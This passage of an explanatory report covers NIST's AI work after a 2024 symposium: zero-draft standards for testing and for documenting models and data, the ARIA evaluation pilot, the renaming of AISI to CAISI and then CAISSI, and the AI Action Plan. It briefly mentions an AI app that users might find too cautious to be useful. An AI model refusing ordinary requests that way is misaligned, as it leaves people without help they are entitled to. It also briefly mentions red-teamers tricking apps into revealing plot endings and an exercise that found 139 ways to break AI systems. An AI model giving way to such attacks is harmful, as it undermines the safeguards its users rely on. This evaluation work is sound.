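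Luccioni called for more transparency, an energy rating for AI models, similar to the US Energy Star label for appliances, and an international certification for "green AI". A bill introduced in Congress in February 2024 would have had NIST develop standards for measuring and reporting AI's environmental impacts. Models and hardware have changed since then, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements to learn how much energy current systems use.

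### How well the accounts cover the panels

The two accounts agree most clearly that responsibility for AI risk extends beyond developers and deployers. But the title of the first panel already referred to actors across the value chain, so this agreement says little about what individual speakers argued. Coverage of the other panels is uneven:

| Panel | What the accounts report |
|---|---|
| Generative AI risk across the value chain | General arguments from Eversheds; three layers of responsibility from Huang |
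| Synthetic content | Huang's own framework and his conversations afterwards; almost nothing the panel said |
| AI standards | Support for setting priorities and involving more people |
| Sociotechnical evaluations | A general recommendation to use them |
| The AI RMF in government | Nothing specific to the panel |
| The AI RMF abroad | Subjects raised by four speakers, identifiable from the agenda |
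| AI's environmental impact | Agreement that the data were inadequate |

Eversheds mentions a White House memo on how federal agencies should buy AI, but the memo came out after the symposium, so it is not evidence of what the government panel discussed. Neither account describes Locascio's keynote.

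## What NIST did after the symposium

The AI Standards Zero Drafts project is the later NIST work most clearly linked to the symposium, where NIST says participants discussed it. NIST launched the project in March 2025, almost six months after the symposium, though some later reports say NIST announced it at the event. Dunietz, who moderated the symposium's standards panel and leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, describes the project in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as work that comes before formal standards development and feeds into it.

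### How a zero draft becomes a standard

NIST started the project because the people it consulted kept asking for AI standards to be written quickly and with help from many more kinds of people. They wanted speed to keep up with the technology and to prevent conflicting frameworks. They wanted the new participants to include researchers and people affected by AI who seldom sit on standards committees. The two requests are hard to combine because more participants usually means more objections to resolve, which takes time.

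NIST's solution is to do part of the work before a committee starts:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to take first and what they should cover.
2. For each topic it chooses, it publishes an outline or concept paper and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
4. It submits the result, called a zero draft, to a standards body as a proposal.

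Anyone can comment by email, and organisations can hold listening sessions with NIST. People who cannot spend years on a committee can therefore influence the text, and the committee gets a complete proposal to work on.

Both current drafts are meant for INCITS/AI, the US committee that Rohit Israni chaired at the time of the symposium. If the committee agrees, it will propose them to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards, whose members can rewrite them. NIST expects to be only one of many contributors there. A nonprofit could get a change into the zero draft, but SC 42, where it may have no seat, could later remove it.

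NIST chose two of the four topics it had proposed: documentation of AI data and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It left out a map of AI terms and system designs, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. The synthetic content draft could have covered common terms for watermarks, signed metadata and similar methods, or ways to measure how well they work. NIST says it chose the topics from public comments and adjusted them to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. Overlap may be why it left out synthetic content, since C2PA was already taking its specification to ISO, but NIST gives no specific reason. It may return to the two omitted topics if it extends the pilot.

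The symposium probably contributed to the project but was not its main source. Eversheds Sutherland reported that the panelists wanted wider participation, and the lack of it is half of the problem NIST set out to solve. But NIST heard the same request repeatedly elsewhere, and it had published its priorities for AI standards two months before the event.

### The outline on testing

NIST released its outline for TEVV in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out a general framework and leaves particular test methods to an appendix, because NIST considers the field too unsettled to standardize them. Much of the outline concerns four words that people in AI often use interchangeably:

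- Evaluation is the general term for judging how far something meets defined criteria, by numbers or by qualitative judgement.
- Verification is evaluation against a specification: did the developer build what the client asked for?
- Validation is evaluation against the intended use: does the product meet the needs of the people who will use it?
- Testing is one method of evaluation, in which an evaluator measures defined characteristics by a fixed, repeatable procedure.

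The specification for the hospital's medical-note summariser might require a summary of under 200 words within ten seconds, which the start-up can verify without visiting a hospital. To validate the product, the hospital has to find out whether doctors get the information they need for the next appointment. It could score summaries of 500 recorded consultations, which is a test, and also interview doctors, which is evaluation but not testing. A summariser could pass verification and fail validation if the specification left out something doctors need.

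Like Weidinger and colleagues, NIST warns that testing each part of a system separately may not be enough. Large models are also hard to divide into parts. Evaluators can often give only probabilities, and their results may go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. The knowledge they need is also spread along the value chain, since the developer who understands a model may not know how customers use it, and the customers don't understand the model itself.

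NIST warns against measuring only what is convenient. For example, if a company defines "security" as the security of its model, its evaluation will miss weaknesses in the servers and software around it. Speakers on the sociotechnical panel made a similar recommendation. However, the framework is so general that two companies could both follow it and still produce results that nobody can compare.

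NIST's project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only an outline for TEVV, and later news gives no sign of a full draft. NIST released a related document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for comment on 7 August but did not label it a zero draft.

### The first full draft: documenting data and models

The documentation draft is further along. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and the first full text in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the text as the first document released in the pilot. It came out 16 months after the project's launch, so any time saved will have to come later, in the committees. NIST does not appear to have submitted it to INCITS/AI yet.

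*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers documents that a company publishes about a dataset or model, whether or not it releases the dataset or model itself. Amironesei and Dunietz expect companies to keep fuller records internally. Public documents can help a customer choose a suitable model, but they can also expose personal data or trade secrets, or help an attacker. The paper therefore advises companies to decide first whom a document is for, to write it during development rather than at the end, and to divide the work among the people who know each part.

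The draft has a template for datasets and another for models. Each also has a "default profile", which divides the template into more detailed entries and is usually stricter. The model template has eight fields:

| Field | What the developer documents | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Which model this is | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks the model is for | Optional | Recommended |
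| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and other terms | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms |
| Design | Structure, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Training methods and data | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Evidence of quality and risks | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, oversight and retirement | Optional | Recommended |
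| Governance | Policies the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

The dataset template is similar, but replaces design and training with a field for what the data contains and where it came from. Using the template is voluntary, and "required" means only that a company must fill in the field to claim that it follows the template.

A company could meet the basic template by identifying its model and saying almost nothing else. The template was kept loose to suit every kind of organisation, and profiles, which anyone may write, are expected to add the detail. A profile for medical data could require a privacy policy, for example, while one for pictures of stars could leave it optional. Profiles can make the template's requirements stricter but not looser. A company must say whether it claims to follow the basic template or a particular profile, and a buyer would need to check which.

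In the default profile for models, the entry for "risk and impact analyses" calls for an analysis of known weaknesses, risks and effects, with evidence. Developers who fill it in should describe the risks that remain after their countermeasures. For generative models, they should also consider whether the model could produce illegal material, such as sexual images of children.

Suppose journalists have reported that medical summarisers sometimes add drugs that no doctor prescribed, and a company now releases a similar model. In its entry, the company might state that the model invented a drug in 12 of 1,000 test summaries, that further training reduced this to 4, and that doctors should check every prescription. It could also link to the full test results. A hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year could then estimate that about 200 would contain an invented drug, if its consultations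 resembled the test cases, and decide whether its doctors could catch these errors.

But the company could leave the entry blank and still claim to follow the default profile. That profile recommends the entry only when someone has publicly documented harm from this model or a similar one, and never requires it. The dataset profile requires the corresponding entry under the same condition. The difference is odd because a model is usually closer to the harm than its training data, and Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain it. It may be an oversight. They also give the wrong number for the dataset entry in their introduction to the profiles.

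The condition also means that the recommendation to analyse the risk does not apply if the company discovers the invented drugs itself and nobody has reported such a case. A separate entry on performance limitations partly closes this gap, because it is recommended whenever an evaluation reveals a limit that users might not notice.

The draft's most serious gap may be its scope. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) had already proposed leaving out complete AI systems, which the original topic could have included. The July draft defines a model as only its structure and learned numbers. If the start-up adds a program that checks each summary against the recording, the template would not cover that program, even though it may determine whether a false prescription reaches a doctor.

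CDT, whose chief executive was on the symposium's standards panel, objected to this limit. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, and it wanted NIST to commit to system documentation as future work. Amironesei and Dunietz do leave it to future work, saying that current practice is less mature, and they ask reviewers how to include some components without covering whole systems. CDT has the better argument about where harm arises, but NIST's caution is reasonable if there is little established practice to standardize.

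Some of the industry response was favourable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the outline for distinguishing between audiences and said NIST's role in bringing government and industry together was essential.

### ARIA and testing with real users

NIST's programme for sociotechnical evaluation, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), began before the symposium and did not depend on it. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* is dated 21 May 2024. The two are linked through Jon Fiscus, who moderated the symposium's sociotechnical panel and later helped write the report on the pilot.

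ARIA tests an application at three levels. Testers check whether it can do what its maker claims (model testing), attack it (red-teaming), and observe people using it normally (field testing). For example, if an app is meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot, model testers could ask it a fixed set of questions, and red-teamers could try to trick it into revealing an ending. Ordinary viewers might come across a spoiler that neither group had thought of, or find the app too cautious to be useful. NIST designed the field tests to show what content people encounter, and how often and for whom it helps or harms.

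Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. NIST used three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Trained annotators assessed the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their experience.

NIST combined these results in "measurement trees". Individual ratings are at the bottom of a tree, and each level above summarises the one below, up to an overall result. If expert annotators gave one app 0.9 and its users gave it 0.5, its simple average would be 0.7, the same as for an app that got 0.7 from both groups. The tree would also show that the two groups rated the first app differently.

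The main result was that the method worked as a procedure. NIST (2025) concluded in its November report that the three kinds of testing could produce both expert judgements and users' perceptions, and that the trees could combine them. This is useful, but it is not evidence that ARIA scores predict harm after release. Seven applications are also too few to say much about AI products in general, and field tests with recruited users can't show effects on society as a whole, the third layer of Weidinger's scheme.

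ARIA evaluates AI systems but does not certify them. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said the pilot had focused on problems common to many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning. Later versions should let an agency or industry adjust the scores to the risks it is willing to accept. The programme was still running in 2026, and NIST set up a group that May to help develop its annotation methods, but there is no sign of results from a second round.

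A related exercise tested NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024, a month after the symposium. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner ran the exercise and recruited red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. Two teams attacked office software from four model owners, using six categories of risk, and then judged how useful the categories were. The exercise tested NIST's guidance more directly than Meta's Open Loop, which relied on companies' feedback.

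The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* appears to describe the same event and names NIST's ARIA programme as the government partner. It says participants found 139 new ways to break the systems, but that the results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. The academic paper has since made part of the exercise public.

### From AISI to CAISI, and a new president's priorities

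The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two months after a US diplomat mentioned it at the symposium. The government had already planned the meeting, so it was not a result of the symposium.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed much of the work on the symposium's programme, but NIST did not need the order to write voluntary guidance. It launched the Zero Drafts project in March 2025, and in 2026 it was still using the priorities in AI 100-5 to explain which standards should come first. When it reorganised its AI consortium that year, NIST cited the 2020 act of Congress, Trump's Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan as grounds.

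In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and, according to NIST (2025), became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a reaction that welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That is largely true of its testing, since CAISI kept making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it also had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome. CAISI's current list of tasks omits synthetic content, one of AISI's original subjects.

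By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "AI", so the name does not mean that the centre studies only machines more intelligent than people. The tasks NIST lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those that SSTI reported for CAISI.

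The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, contains more than 90 recommended actions. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) says the plan names it in over 25. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, also from that month, counts 31 actions for NIST to lead and 15 to support, perhaps because it includes tasks that the plan gave to the Commerce Department as a whole. Several of them affect subjects from the symposium:

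- NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In March 2026 the revised framework was still to come.
- It is to publish guidance that helps federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves.
- It is to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline and benchmark.

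At the symposium, climate change had its own panel, and misinformation was one of the main concerns about synthetic content. Both subjects remain part of NIST's work. In March 2026 NIST still listed energy use as a subject for standards once the science is ready, and one of the consortium's groups studies misinformation from language models used in intelligence analysis. Work on deepfakes has moved towards the narrower question of whether forensic examiners can give courts reliable evidence about a recording.

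### Who does what at NIST now

The Information Technology Laboratory and CAISSI still divide the work roughly as NAIIL and AISI did in 2024:

| Work | Information Technology Laboratory | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trustworthiness of AI systems, for example through ARIA | Capabilities and national security risks of US and foreign models |
| Guidance | Managing AI's risks and benefits | Evaluating and securing advanced models |
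| Standards | Zero drafts and work in SC 42 | Help for industry, together with other NIST staff |
| Access to models | Through participants in its evaluations | Through voluntary agreements with developers, including before release |

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on its newest guidance, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is about measuring "uplift", which means how much more people can do with AI than without it. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. The draft continues work that began with AISI's misuse guidelines.

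The division is not strict, since both bodies write about evaluation and deal with incidents, meaning attacks on AI systems or harm the systems cause. CAISI has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and NIST's cybersecurity programme held a workshop on incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. The symposium's first panel had also discussed these responsibilities, but NIST attributes the workshop to the AI Action Plan.
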